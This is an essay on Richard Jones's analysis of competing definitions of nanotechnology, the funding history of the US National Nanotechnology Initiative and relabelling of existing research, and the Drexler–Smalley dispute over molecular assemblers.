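# Richard Jones on nanotechnology's definition, the US National Nanotechnology Initiative and the sidelining of Eric Drexler

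## What the word "nanotechnology" has meant

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the nanoscale, which runs from about one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) to about a hundred or a few hundred nanometres. A medium-sized molecule is about one nanometre across, and a typical bacterium is about a thousand. Governments use the word in this broad sense when they fund research. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made the word famous in 1986, used it much more narrowly to mean molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. In 2000 the US government used the word in naming its National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates federal research across many sciences. People have argued ever since about what the word should cover, and about whether Drexler's proposal lost funding and a fair hearing when others took over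 the word.

Richard Jones, a British experimental polymer physicist, has taken part in that argument since 2004, when he published the book *Soft Machines* and, in August, began a blog of the same name. In *Richard Jones*, a self-portrait for another nanotechnology blog, Jones (2005) explained that he studies how large molecules behave at surfaces and interfaces. He was then at the University of Sheffield. By 2007, according to Physics World's *Blog life* (2007), he was also senior strategic adviser on nanotechnology to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public research funder, so he writes as an insider in the publicly funded field. In an interview excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he called himself "both a fan of Eric Drexler and a critic", though more a critic of Drexler's fans.

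### Taniguchi and Drexler

Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science coined the word in 1974 while writing about ultra-high-precision machining. He wanted a name for technology that strives for precision of about one nanometre, according to *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003). The nanometre in this definition is a tolerance, the distance a finished surface may deviate from its design, and the object itself can be any size.

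Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that he had introduced the term in 1986 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman's vision of nanomachines "creating atomically precise products". Taniguchi had used the word twelve years earlier in an unrelated sense, but Drexler's sense was the one that reached the public.

Drexler developed the idea in three publications. "Molecular Engineering", a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proposed a general capability for manipulating molecules. The molecular machinery of living cells already builds every organism on Earth, and Drexler reasoned that engineers could adapt such machinery to build non-living things. *Engines of Creation* (1986) presented the idea to a general audience and introduced the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could, in words Keiper quotes, "place atoms in almost any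 reasonable arrangement". A single assembler would make almost nothing in a useful time, so Drexler proposed that assemblers first copy themselves. If each one makes one copy per generation, thirty generations turn one assembler into about a billion. In his main example, technicians make a rocket engine by pumping replicating assemblers into a vat, adding a "seed" that holds the plans, and supplying fuel and raw materials. They take out a seamless engine in less than a day. Drexler also warned that replication could lead to grey goo, his phrase for runaway self-replicating machines that consume the living world.

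*Nanosystems* (1992) was a technical book of equations and designs. Its machines look like shrunken factory equipment, with gears and bearings made of diamond-like carbon, and they work by moving reactive fragments of molecules into position. Drexler summarized the approach by saying that molecular manufacturing "applies the principles of mechanical engineering to chemistry". He also later gave up the vat of replicators. By 2004 he was describing desktop-sized factories with nanoscale parts and arguing that machines that do not copy themselves would do the job more simply.

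Jones finds one idea common to these versions, which he calls matter as software. In his Soft Machines essay *Nanotechnology and visions of the future (part 1)* (2007), he explains it by analogy with a compact disc, which stores music as a string of digits that can be played back anywhere. If an object is just a list of the positions of its atoms, engineers can store a chair or a steak as a file too, and the assembler is the printer. Jones suspects that this is why Drexler's idea appealed so much to people in information technology. The analogy also shows that Drexler defines nanotechnology by a machine's ability to build to any atomic plan, and that the nanometre comes in only because atoms are small.

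### The official definition

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in a speech at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. The NNI coordinates spending by existing agencies and has no laboratories of its own. It began with six agencies, including the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health. It is still running, and the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* lists a request of $1.45 billion for it.

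The planners of the National Nanotechnology Initiative used more than one definition. The workshop report that helped prepare for the initiative, the National Science and Technology Council's *Nanotechnology Research Directions* (1999), has two within a few pages. The executive summary refers to controlling matter "at the level of atoms, molecules, and supramolecular structures" (the last being assemblies of several molecules). The technical summary requires only "functional structures with at least one characteristic dimension measured in nanometers", which would include a thin film a metre wide. The plan that went to Congress the following February, the council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), has the most Drexler-like wording of the three. It defines the field by the ability to build with molecules, "atom by atom, to create large structures". The next sentence is about size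 and the changes in behaviour that appear between 1 and 100 nanometres.

The National Academies' *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) explains that the White House budget office needed a rule for deciding which federal programmes to count as nanotechnology. The rule, preserved on a National Institutes of Health page titled *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, covers research at "approximately 1-100 nanometers" on structures that have novel properties because of their size, and it leaves out the phrase "atom by atom".

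Congress, by contrast, set no length in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The Act defines nanotechnology as the science and technology that will enable people to "understand, measure, manipulate, and manufacture at the atomic, molecular, and supramolecular levels", with the aim of creating things that have "fundamentally new molecular organization, properties, and functions". This definition is still law, and its wording is the same in the U.S. Congress text of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023), which includes amendments up to December 2022.

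The NNI's working definition meanwhile got shorter. The National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006) lists three factors: the 1 to 100 nanometre range, novel properties due to size, and an "ability for atomic-scale control or manipulation". The NNI's web page *About Nanotechnology* now defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". This wording no longer separately requires atomic-scale control, so a researcher who controls structure at fifty nanometres need not control individual atoms. The change caused dismay at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. In *A better nanotechnology definition*, Christine wrote that the older wording was confusing but at least attempted something better than "anything 1-100 nm", and concluded that the NNI had given up.

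In the blog archive headed *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Jones questions the 100-nanometre upper limit and defines the nanoscale by reference to human tools instead. Bare hands can manage things from about half a metre down to half a millimetre, a factor of a thousand. The light microscope extends that by another factor of a thousand, to half a micrometre. His nanoscale covers the next factor of a thousand, from 500 nanometres down to half a nanometre, the size of a small molecule. He sees no fundamental reason to use 100 nanometres instead, except that the figure has the authority of President Clinton, whom he describes as "famous for the precision of his use of language".

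Defenders of a sharp limit usually say that the nanoscale begins where quantum effects take over. Jones answers that size effects set in at different lengths for different phenomena, so no single figure can mark the limit. Quantum mechanics also governs many large things, such as magnets, while nearly all of cell biology happens at the nanoscale without directly involving quantum effects.

He is right about the figure, though he admits that his own limits are conventions too. His objection does not apply to the NNI's other condition, novel properties. Jones accepts that materials often behave differently when finely divided, partly because a small particle has proportionally more surface. But a cut-off matters to researchers who work at 200 nanometres and want that work counted as nanotechnology. The National Institutes of Health had to issue its own clarification, because much biomedical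 research deals with features that are smaller than a micrometre but not small enough to meet the cut-off.

### Jones's classification

Jones thought the main problem was that one word covered too many unlike things, which a different upper limit would not have fixed. According to Keiper, a National Science Foundation official told Congress that photography was a "relatively old" branch of nanotechnology. In 2004 Jones tried to divide the term into narrower categories.

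Jones began by separating nanoscience from nanotechnology. He describes nanoscience as the study and manipulation of matter at the nanoscale, where physics, chemistry, materials science and biology overlap. Much of it is old, since metallurgists, colloid scientists and polymer scientists had worked on nanoscale structure for many years, and the novelty was in combining their methods. He defines nanotechnology as an engineering discipline that uses this science to make usable and economically viable products. He warned that anyone who invests in nanoscience thinking it is nanotechnology is "sure to be disappointed". By this standard, much of what the NNI counts as nanotechnology is nanoscience, since the NNI's definition starts with the word "understanding".

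He then divided nanotechnology into three categories, both in his Soft Machines post *What is this thing called nanotechnology?* and in *The future of nanotechnology*, an August 2004 article in Physics World.

- **Incremental nanotechnology** improves ordinary materials by controlling their nanoscale structure. Clay particles stiffen a plastic; a thin coating keeps stains off a fabric. Most products sold as nanotechnology belong here. Jones thinks the science sound and the products often much better than their predecessors, but sees no decisive break with the past.
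- **Evolutionary nanotechnology** scales existing kinds of device down to the nanoscale. The devices do something: they sense a pollutant, emit laser light, or release a drug when triggered.
- **Radical nanotechnology** means sophisticated nanoscale machines that work with nanoscale precision.

A reader of the blog objected that "scaling down" described Drexler better than anyone, given his gears and pulleys. Jones replied that he meant things like microelectromechanical systems, the tiny moving parts in airbag sensors, as engineers shrink them further. The reader still had a point, because Drexler's parts are familiar ones made very small. He belongs in the radical class because of the sophistication and precision of the machines he wanted to build from them. Jones had said from the start that his boundaries were "porous and arbitrary".

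The most important point in the scheme is that radical nanotechnology includes more than Drexler's version. Drexler's best argument, Jones says, was that cells are full of nanoscale machines: motors that drive muscle, pumps that move ions through membranes, and ribosomes that build proteins one amino acid at a time. Their existence proves that some form of radical nanotechnology is possible, but not that Drexler's is. Cell machines are soft, work in water, and exploit two features of the nanoscale: the constant jostling by surrounding molecules (Brownian motion) and the tendency of surfaces to stick. Rigid diamond-like machinery has to be designed to work despite both.

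Jones therefore names two other routes. In bionanotechnology, researchers take working parts out of cells and reassemble them in artificial settings. In biomimetic nanotechnology, they apply biology's design principles to synthetic materials. Jones did not think Drexler's route broke any law of physics, but he considered it the least likely of the available routes to deliver results. Drexler replied in a letter that a mature technology might end up as far from biology "as a jet aircraft is from a bird". Jones answered that their goals were the same and that experiments would settle the matter. Jones thus rejects molecular manufacturing but still believes in radical nanotechnology.

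### Four test cases

The definitions come apart when one applies them to particular things.

| | Taniguchi | Drexler | NNI today | 2003 Act | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain-resistant trousers | Out | Out | In | Doubtful | Incremental |
| Quantum-dot laser | Doubtful | Out | In | In | Evolutionary |
| Brewing beer | Out | Out | Depends on "control" | Depends on "manipulate" | Out, by judgement |
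| Diamond-like assembler | Doubtful | In | In | In | Radical |

The trousers count as nanotechnology under the NNI's definition because a layer less than 100 nanometres thick changes how liquids wet the cloth. They are not made by placing individual atoms, so the "atom by atom" wording of 2000, read literally, would have excluded them. Whether they qualify under the Act depends on whether the coating has a "fundamentally new molecular organization", which could be argued either way. Drexler told Wired News in 2003 that if research on waterproof coatings counted, "then the term has become almost meaningless", and he began using "molecular manufacturing" for his own proposal.

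A quantum dot is a speck of semiconductor so small that its size sets the colour of the light it emits. Lasers made from such dots are the best fit for the NNI's definition, because their useful property comes directly from the dots' size. Making them also requires nanometre precision, which would have interested Taniguchi, but manufacturers typically grow the dots rather than machine them. Drexler's definition excludes these lasers because no programmable machine puts the atoms in place.

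Jones himself raised beer as a hard case in the comments under his post. Enzymes in yeast turn sugar into alcohol by holding molecules in exactly the right position, so they are very precise nanoscale machines. Beer meets the criteria of size and novelty. It fails on "control" only if that means deliberate design at the nanoscale, since a brewer controls the temperature and the ingredients but leaves the molecules to the yeast. Drexler's definition excludes beer more clearly, because nobody can reprogram the yeast's enzymes to make a rocket engine. Jones's own scheme works less well here, because his description of radical nanotechnology fits the enzymes word for word. He said only that people would be "rightly sceptical" of calling beer nanotechnology, that viruses modified for gene therapy were starting to look very much like nanotechnology, and that the line between the two was very hard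 to draw.

If an assembler existed, it would meet nearly every definition of nanotechnology. The NNI's definition would cover it on the same terms as the trousers. Taniguchi's is harder to apply, because an assembler would beat his one-nanometre precision without machining anything. Jones classes the assembler as radical nanotechnology, but it does not yet pass his stricter test, that nanotechnology makes economically viable products. Keiper reported in 2003 that nobody knew how to build one.

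## How funding gathered many fields under one name

In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, Jones (2011) tries to explain why so many established fields took up the name nanotechnology. He argues that nanotechnology is better understood as a "socio-political project" than as a new scientific field, and that political and cultural forces did more than scientists to create it. He rejects any single founding event. Feynman's 1959 lecture, which many histories treat as the start, had little immediate effect, and Britain began a government nanotechnology programme in 1988, twelve years before President Clinton's speech.

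Jones, an insider, warns that his observations are personal and "not based on systematic study". Budget records and the work of historians and sociologists support his account of relabelling better than his claim that outsiders imposed the project on science.

### Money attached to a word

The process Jones describes speeds up when governments fund research under a particular name. According to a White House fact sheet, President Clinton asked Congress in January 2000 for $497 million for the NNI's first year, up from the $270 million its six agencies were already spending. Jones has given $497 million as the initiative's first budget, but that was the request, which a correction on the fact sheet lowers to $495 million. Congress approved less; Nextgov's *Congress gives nod to nanotechnology* (2000) put the six agencies' funding at $423 million.

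The National Academies later gave a first-year total of $464 million, which became the official figure. More than half of the difference comes from the Department of Commerce, which is listed at $33 million in the later count but only $10 million in the Foresight Institute's *U.S. Nat'l Nanotech Initiative funded at 85% for 2001*. The later count also includes three agencies outside the original six.

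Totals can shift like this because the NNI's budget is the sum of what each agency reports. An agency can raise the national figure by spending more on nanoscale research or by describing more of its existing research as nanotechnology. Congress approved about $605 million for 2002, roughly $140 million more than the year before. The National Academies cite some officials on the NNI's coordinating committee who attributed 25 to 30 per cent of that rise to the reclassification or reallocation of existing research. For 2003 the administration requested another $105 million, and officials said that only the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health were adding new funds. Those two agencies accounted for $24 million of the increase, so the other $81 million or so must have come out of money the agencies already had.

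This is good evidence for relabelling, but an agency that reallocates money may be paying for different research, and the figures do not distinguish this from a change of label. The same doubt applies to the growth rates that people quote for the field. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, the historian W. Patrick McCray (2005) found that federal funding rose by some 850 per cent in little more than five years, from $115 million in 1997. But the White House acknowledged in *Nanotechnology R&D* that spending before 2001 "can only be estimated", so nobody knows how much of the rise was new research.

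Scientists had the same incentive as agencies. Jones writes that once the money was there, existing fields had a clear reason to align themselves with the project, and many already had rhetoric they could adapt to it. In *Identifying Nanotechnology in Society* (2006), the physicist Charles Tahan agrees, saying of adopting the label that "it helps with funding". He thinks society thrust the label on science from outside. At a conference on quantum nanoscience, he heard a physics professor ask, "Can't we just call it novel-technology?"

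Jones and Tahan are insiders reporting what they saw. The sociologist Stine Grodal provides more systematic evidence in *Field Expansion and Contraction* (2018), which follows five communities with a stake in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials widened the field first, to bring in money and cultural standing. The growing resources then enticed scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers to claim membership. Jones describes the same order of events. Grodal also found a later narrowing that Jones does not describe. The newcomers threatened the futurists' and officials' identity and access to resources, and these two groups began to narrow the field again.

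Jones thinks the relabelling was easier because some branches of physical science had come to value theory less and working devices more. Leading journals were printing articles that he sums up as "we made a nanowidget". Researchers who already made small devices needed to change little except how they described their work.

### Promises and products

Some of the fields grouped under the name had exciting prospects but few results, while others had unglamorous products already on sale. Jones sees a symbiosis between the two. The existing products make the promises more credible, and they seem more interesting themselves when presented as the first signs of a revolution. Together, the two kinds of field make a better case for further funding than either could alone.

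Molecular electronics aims to build circuits whose components are single molecules. Jones says the field went through repeated waves of excitement and disillusionment. In 1992 the physicist John Hopfield complained that it suffered from "an excess of imagination and a deficiency of accomplishment". Then Jan-Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, published a series of papers in *Science* and *Nature* that seemed to deliver what the field had promised, until it emerged that he had fabricated data. Meanwhile, plastic electronics, a more ordinary related field that uses thin films of conducting polymer, was starting to yield products that companies could sell, though not everyone accepted it as nanotechnology.

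Materials science supplied many of the early products, but its central ideas were old. A. A. Griffith, for example, showed in 1920 that thin glass fibres are stronger than thick ones. When carbon nanotubes were discovered in 1991, researchers could apply ideas they already used for carbon fibre. Block copolymers, which belong to Jones's own field, were also familiar. They are chain molecules made of two or more different polymers joined end to end. The different sections tend to separate, as oil and water do, but the bonds between them keep them close, so the material by itself forms a pattern a few nanometres or tens of nanometres across. Theorists understood this well. Industry already used it on a large scale, including in the coating on the stain-resistant trousers, and did not need the word nanotechnology to sell the material.

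Jones illustrates the symbiosis but does not test it. He would need a different kind of study to show that trousers led investors or officials to believe in molecular circuits. He does note an exception in microelectronics, which had the most successful nanoscale products but took little part in the exchange, because it had delivered what it promised before the rhetoric about nanotechnology reached its height. Tahan quotes Craig Barrett, formerly chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, who in 2004 called nanotechnology a "buzzword". Barrett said every transistor Intel made was smaller than 100 nanometres, so by the formal definition the company's entire investment was in nanotechnology. Tahan rejects this because quantum effects at that size were a nuisance to chipmakers, who did not exploit them. Either way, Intel did not need the label to raise money. But a participant told McCray that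 the semiconductor industry's lobbying in the summer of 2000 was a "critical factor" in getting the NNI through Congress.

### Separate fields, shared laboratories

Jones found no evidence that the fields had merged or were likely to. Each kept its own leaders, heroes and famous victories. The historian Cyrus Mody had earlier reached much the same view in *Small, but Determined* (2004). He called nanotechnology a "community of communities" in which surface scientists, chemists, biologists and electrical engineers worked under one organisational umbrella, though few had tried to claim that their kinds of expertise were interchangeable.

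Federal funding under the nanotechnology name nonetheless grew. McCray puts it at almost $1 billion in 2004. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives $2.25 billion for 2024 and an estimated $2.12 billion for 2025. The total since 2001 is nearly $47 billion, including the $1.45 billion that President Trump requested for 2026. His request is about a third below the 2025 level. It would cut the National Science Foundation's share from $404 million to $131 million and the National Institutes of Health's from $762 million to $459 million, while the Department of War (formerly Defense) would get slightly more. Like President Clinton's $495 million, this is a request, and Congress decides what the agencies receive.

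The total still depends on what agencies choose to count. NASA's figures now include work by its science directorate that it did not previously report. The council's graph of annual funding leaves out $2.9 billion that the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority invested in 2020, more than the whole NNI budget for 2024.

In a 2025 review, the National Academies attributed the initiative's broad scope to its definition, which is based on a range of sizes relevant to many disciplines. They recommended that Congress renew the NNI as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and direct it towards shared instruments, staff and facilities, a proposal the government is considering. Jones had predicted in 2011 that the separate fields would probably outlive nanotechnology. The Academies' plan would suit that outcome, because researchers in different fields can use the same microscopes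 and clean rooms. Older fields once gained glamour from the name nanotechnology, but the council now justifies nanotechnology largely by its usefulness to newer fields such as artificial intelligence, quantum information science and semiconductors.

### Why it happened when it did

Jones traces the causes to economic changes in the United States and Britain after 1980. For decades after the Second World War, large companies with little competition had paid for laboratories that did both speculative science and product development, and that connected universities to industry. Bell Labs was as famous for its Nobel prizes as for its inventions. Its parent company, AT&T, lost its telephone monopoly in 1984, and the laboratory shrank until AT&T spun it off in 1996 as part of a new company, Lucent. In Britain the chemical company ICI fought off a hostile takeover bid in 1991, but the reorganisations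 that followed soon ended its corporate laboratories.

Universities took over part of this role. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let American universities own the patents on inventions made with federal money, and other countries adopted similar policies. Academics could now found spin-out companies, and physical scientists saw colleagues in biotechnology grow rich. Spin-outs need patents, and devices are easier to patent than theories, which helps explain the taste for nanowidgets. Some nanotechnology companies did little more than hold patents, leaving manufacturing and marketing to contractors. Jones doubts that this approach works well for materials, because it undervalues the practical know-how that manufacturing needs, and because venture capitalists want returns sooner than a complicated new material can provide them.

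McCray also stresses the Bayh-Dole Act, but he gives more weight to the end of the Cold War, after which economic competition replaced military rivalry with the Soviet Union as the justification for spending on basic science. Japan had pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, and advocates of the NNI told Congress that America was falling behind. Jones instead describes China as the feared rival. McCray adds that a broad label was politically useful because the NNI could offer something to many disciplines and regions. Critics had attacked the Superconducting Supercollider, a giant particle accelerator, as a project for one small research community and one state. Senator Trent Lott praised the NNI in the hope that it would bring research facilities to places like Mississippi.

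McCray's history fits less well with Jones's view that outsiders imposed nanotechnology on science. The NNI's chief promoter was Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer who joined the National Science Foundation in 1990 and began with a small programme on nanoparticles. In 1997 he organised a workshop with two university researchers to survey work around the world. In March 1999 he presented a plan costing about $500 million to two White House officials, and that June the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley urged Congress to back a national initiative. Some scientists were uneasy that Roco seemed to have decided before the survey that America was doing too little. Whether outsiders imposed the project on science depends partly on whether Roco counts as a scientist or an official. Jones is right that most researchers joined a project others had designed, but scientists played a prominent part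 in designing it.

### The economy of promises

Jones had examined the promises in an essay for *Nature Nanotechnology*, which he reposted on his blog as *The Economy of Promises* (2008). In an economy of promises, research gains money and attention in return for claims about its future effects. His main example is the US National Cancer Institute's plan for nanotechnology, which opens with the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015". The institute never says nanotechnology will do this, but Jones asks whether it was wise to make it so easy for readers to think it does.

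He then asks how far scientists are to blame. He says the wilder visions of nanobots and assemblers came from outside mainstream science, though J. Storrs Hall replied in the Foresight Institute's *Parricide* that scientists took on those promises when they adopted the word "nanotechnology". Jones also criticizes his colleagues, many of whom go along when university press offices remove the caveats from research papers and announce that a sound but modest result "could" transform medicine. Drawing on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, he adds that even ethicists contribute, because debating the ethics of an extreme technology sets aside whether it is practical and so lends it credibility.

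Jones finds a deeper cause in the research proposal, whose purpose is to make promises. As funders demand economic benefits, applicants learn to state tenuous hopes firmly. He suspects they excuse themselves by reasoning that science as a whole changes the world, even if their own project probably will not. His guess is plausible. But the public remembers the particular promises, such as nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter".

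Research may still need promises. Gaillard and Hachana (2025) point out in *The rise and fall of promises* that promises also foster confidence and cooperation. Jones asked only that scientists promise responsibly.

### Who chooses the priorities

If funding goes to the most attractive promises, the people who make them influence what science is for. Under the older view, which the engineer and administrator Vannevar Bush set out in 1945, the state paid for basic research without asking about its uses, and trusted that uses would follow. By 2011 governments increasingly wanted research aimed at needs such as clean energy or the care of an ageing population. Jones saw much to like in this, but it raised the question of who decides what society needs, and how such choices "acquire democratic legitimacy". Experts can judge what is feasible in their own discipline, but they have no special authority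 on what a society should want. Jones also asked who examines the social theories that scientists bring to these decisions.

Britain tried to involve the public early. Disputes over genetically modified crops and mad cow disease had damaged trust in science, and the scientific establishment first responded by teaching people more science. Critics such as the sociologist Brian Wynne called this the "deficit model", because it treats public doubt as a lack of knowledge. These critics and others wanted a two-way discussion before companies and governments committed themselves to a technology. After Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology, the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their 2004 report called for this kind of discussion.

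One result was the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, which Jones chaired. As he explained in *Grey Goo won't get you across the Valley of Death*, the government funded the group and the charity Involve ran it, to study public engagement exercises in Britain and abroad. Many hoped these exercises would prevent a repeat of the fight over genetically modified crops, and some had fears of grey goo in mind. Others, including Jones, thought the public could help funders make better decisions. Mody reports in *The larger world of nano* that public attitudes in America and Europe differ from what nanoscientists and policymakers believe them to be, which was a reason to ask people directly.

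Some scientists opposed the practice as an attack on their independence, politicians could say that elected representatives already speak for the public, and free-market purists held that customers decide well enough by what they buy. The practice was also slow and expensive. By 2011 Jones could cite at least one exercise, on nanomedicine, that had directly informed a decision about what research to fund.

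## How Drexler's vision lost its standing among scientists and businesses

In his 2007 essay on Soft Machines, Jones writes that the NNI's early publicity sounded rather like Drexler. Scientists seldom invoked Drexler's vision openly, but they did not go out of their way to refute it, and Jones suspects that it was useful to have in the background. This changed when the September 2001 issue of Scientific American carried several fierce criticisms. Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley then argued in public, with increasing bitterness. By 2007, Jones says, Drexler's ideas had little credibility left with scientists or business people.

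Documents from the period support most of this history, but they show that scientists began to object well before 2001.

### The brochure and the first critics

Jones's example of the early publicity is the brochure *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, which the science writer Ivan Amato wrote for a White House working group in September 1999, four months before President Clinton announced the initiative. Both its title and its text resemble Drexler's writing. Amato (1999) asked what people could do if they built things as nature does, "atom by atom and molecule by molecule", and imagined paint that would make an aircraft invisible against the sky. But he never mentioned Drexler, and he contrasted "futurists steeped in the culture of science fiction" with the more cautious researchers who were now making projections too. So the government was already keeping some distance from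 Drexler while it borrowed his kind of language.

In April 1996, Stix reported in *Waiting for Breakthroughs* that researchers who worked at the nanoscale disputed the "nanoists'" prophecy of global abundance. Drexler's ally Ralph Merkle, who worked at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, wrote a reply for the Foresight Institute, and Scientific American's *Molecular Machines* called his reply "vehement".

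Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, raised his objections in November 1997, when he was the keynote speaker at the Foresight Institute's own conference. He told Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, that assemblers faced two problems, "fat fingers and sticky fingers", and that he was not sure the people at the conference appreciated how serious these were. But if the assembler's finger had a catalyst or an enzyme at the end, he said, "I think you can do it". He also said that chemists had at first seen the field as a lunatic fringe, but some younger ones were starting to ask whether they could build the molecules it needed.

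For a while Drexler's standing seemed to improve. The physicist Steven Chu, another Nobel laureate, gave the keynote at the next year's conference, which had "hit the scientific big time", according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999). In 2001 Smalley took the new step of calling assemblers impossible, in a magazine with a large general readership.

### Joy's article and the fear of grey goo

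Jones's history does not mention an article that probably contributed to this change. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. Its introduction warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Drexler had written about grey goo fourteen years earlier, but the idea did not really reach the public until Joy's article, according to Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*. Michael Crichton took it up in his 2002 thriller *Prey*.

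Joy's essay appeared while Congress was still considering the NNI's first budget. Drexler's organisation, later called the Foresight Nanotech Institute, says that Smalley feared for government funding and tried to dismiss Joy's concerns by arguing that Drexler's machines could not exist. The institute was not neutral, but other evidence supports its account. Baum (2003) reported in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Smalley thought speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler also quoted Smalley as saying that people should not let "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away, and that the NNI should go forward.

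Smalley was already making these objections in 1997, so fear of a public backlash cannot have prompted them, but it may well explain why he stopped suggesting a way round them.

In a long post on the Soft Machines page *New book on Nanoscale Science and Technology*, Jones noted that scientists and business people had met the idea of grey goo with "open ridicule", and he argued that it deserved a critical examination. Runaway replicators would be a new form of life that could outcompete all existing life. Evolution has had billions of years to adapt cells to the physics of the nanoscale, so Jones thought it very unlikely that engineers could do so much better. In his 2004 Physics World article, he called the feat unrealistic for at least twenty years. His argument could reassure the public without ruling out every kind of radical nanotechnology.

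### The September 2001 issue

*Scientific American* did give Drexler space in the issue for *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2001), in which he predicted that tiny robots would revolutionise manufacturing. According to the Foresight Institute's *Special issue of Scientific American devoted to nanotech*, Gary Stix elsewhere in the issue compared Drexler's contribution to that of *Star Trek*, as a fantasy that would still draw people into the field.

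Smalley's *Scientific American* essay, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, opened by asking how soon Drexler's robots would arrive. The reply, printed under the title, was "The simple answer is never". Finney (2001) copied the main argument into a mailing-list message, *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. Smalley argued that because a chemical bond is sensitive to the position of every atom nearby, a robot arm adding one atom to a structure must also control all the neighbouring atoms. He supposed that it would need another arm for each of them, all working in a space about one nanometre across. The fingers are made of atoms, so they cannot all fit, and this is the fat fingers problem. The sticky fingers problem is that an atom will bond to the finger carrying it, so the arm often cannot release it in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and unavoidable.

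George Whitesides, a chemist at Harvard, made similar points in *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001). He compared the assembler's task to building a watch out of parts coated in strong glue. Jones writes that both Smalley and Whitesides argued that Drexler's vision was impossible. This is true of Smalley, but Whitesides wrote only that the assembler "seems" unworkable from a chemist's point of view. He also stressed that cells are full of nanoscale machines, and asked whether designers should look to a General Motors assembly line or to the inside of a bacterium. He thought new systems for building such machines might end up looking much like biology, which is close to Jones's own view.

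Drexler and seven colleagues wrote a rebuttal to Whitesides. On its web page *Scientific American (September 2001)*, the nanotechnology company Zyvex, which that issue had mentioned, told visitors they would be "better served" by the rebuttal.

### The exchange of 2003

Drexler answered Smalley in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three more letters. He complained that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. His assemblers would hold a reactive molecule in the right place and let it react, rather than pick up single atoms. Like enzymes, they neither had nor needed "Smalley fingers", because the atoms inside the molecule stay bonded to their neighbours throughout. One of Drexler's designs, which the magazine illustrated, also deals with stickiness. The tool pushes a carbon-containing fragment into a surface, twists ninety degrees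 to break one of the two bonds holding the fragment, and then pulls away to break the other.

This is a good answer to Smalley's 2001 essay. But Drexler had helped create the picture Smalley attacked, because *Engines of Creation* described assemblers that could place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement.

In reply Smalley apologised for any offence and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. He argued that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and could not make anything that is unstable in it. Living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. If assemblers worked without water, he said, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

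Drexler said his factories contained no enzymes. He described conveyors and positioning devices that would bring molecules together under computer control. He argued that this would prevent most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet. If a step gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose another product.

In his last letter, Smalley conceded that a robot arm can make two molecules react, but maintained that the reaction will usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list". He also told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children", and described a talk he had given to about 700 school students near Houston. Nearly half of the thirty students whose essays on nanotechnology he had read assumed that self-replicating robots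 were possible.

### Jones's verdict

Jones doubted that molecular manufacturing would work, but he also thought a central part of Smalley's case against it was wrong. He explained why in a 2004 post on the Soft Machines page *If biology is so smart*. Smalley had written that reacting molecules must follow a particular path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace", whose dimensions are all the ways in which the atoms can move. He thought this space was too vast for a robot arm to guide the molecules through it. Jones asked what guides them in an ordinary flask, where there is no arm.

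He answered that the atoms' energy guides them. This energy changes with their positions, and a chemist can picture it as the height of a landscape. The starting materials sit in one deep valley and the product in another, with a pass between them. Molecules almost always cross by the pass, because any other route takes far more energy. If one of the molecules is fixed to a surface, the atoms have fewer ways to move and the landscape becomes simpler. Smalley's reasoning would therefore rule out ordinary chemistry as well as Drexler's.

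Jones also pointed to an experiment in which researchers brought two iodobenzene molecules together and joined them into one molecule of biphenyl. They used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled this out. But he noted that the researchers worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero, and that they had to use electrons from the tip to make the molecules react because pushing them together was not enough.

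One experiment and a general argument about landscapes do not show how many reactions would work this way, so Smalley's "very short list" was still a reasonable objection. However, it concerns how much an assembler could make and does not prove that one is impossible.

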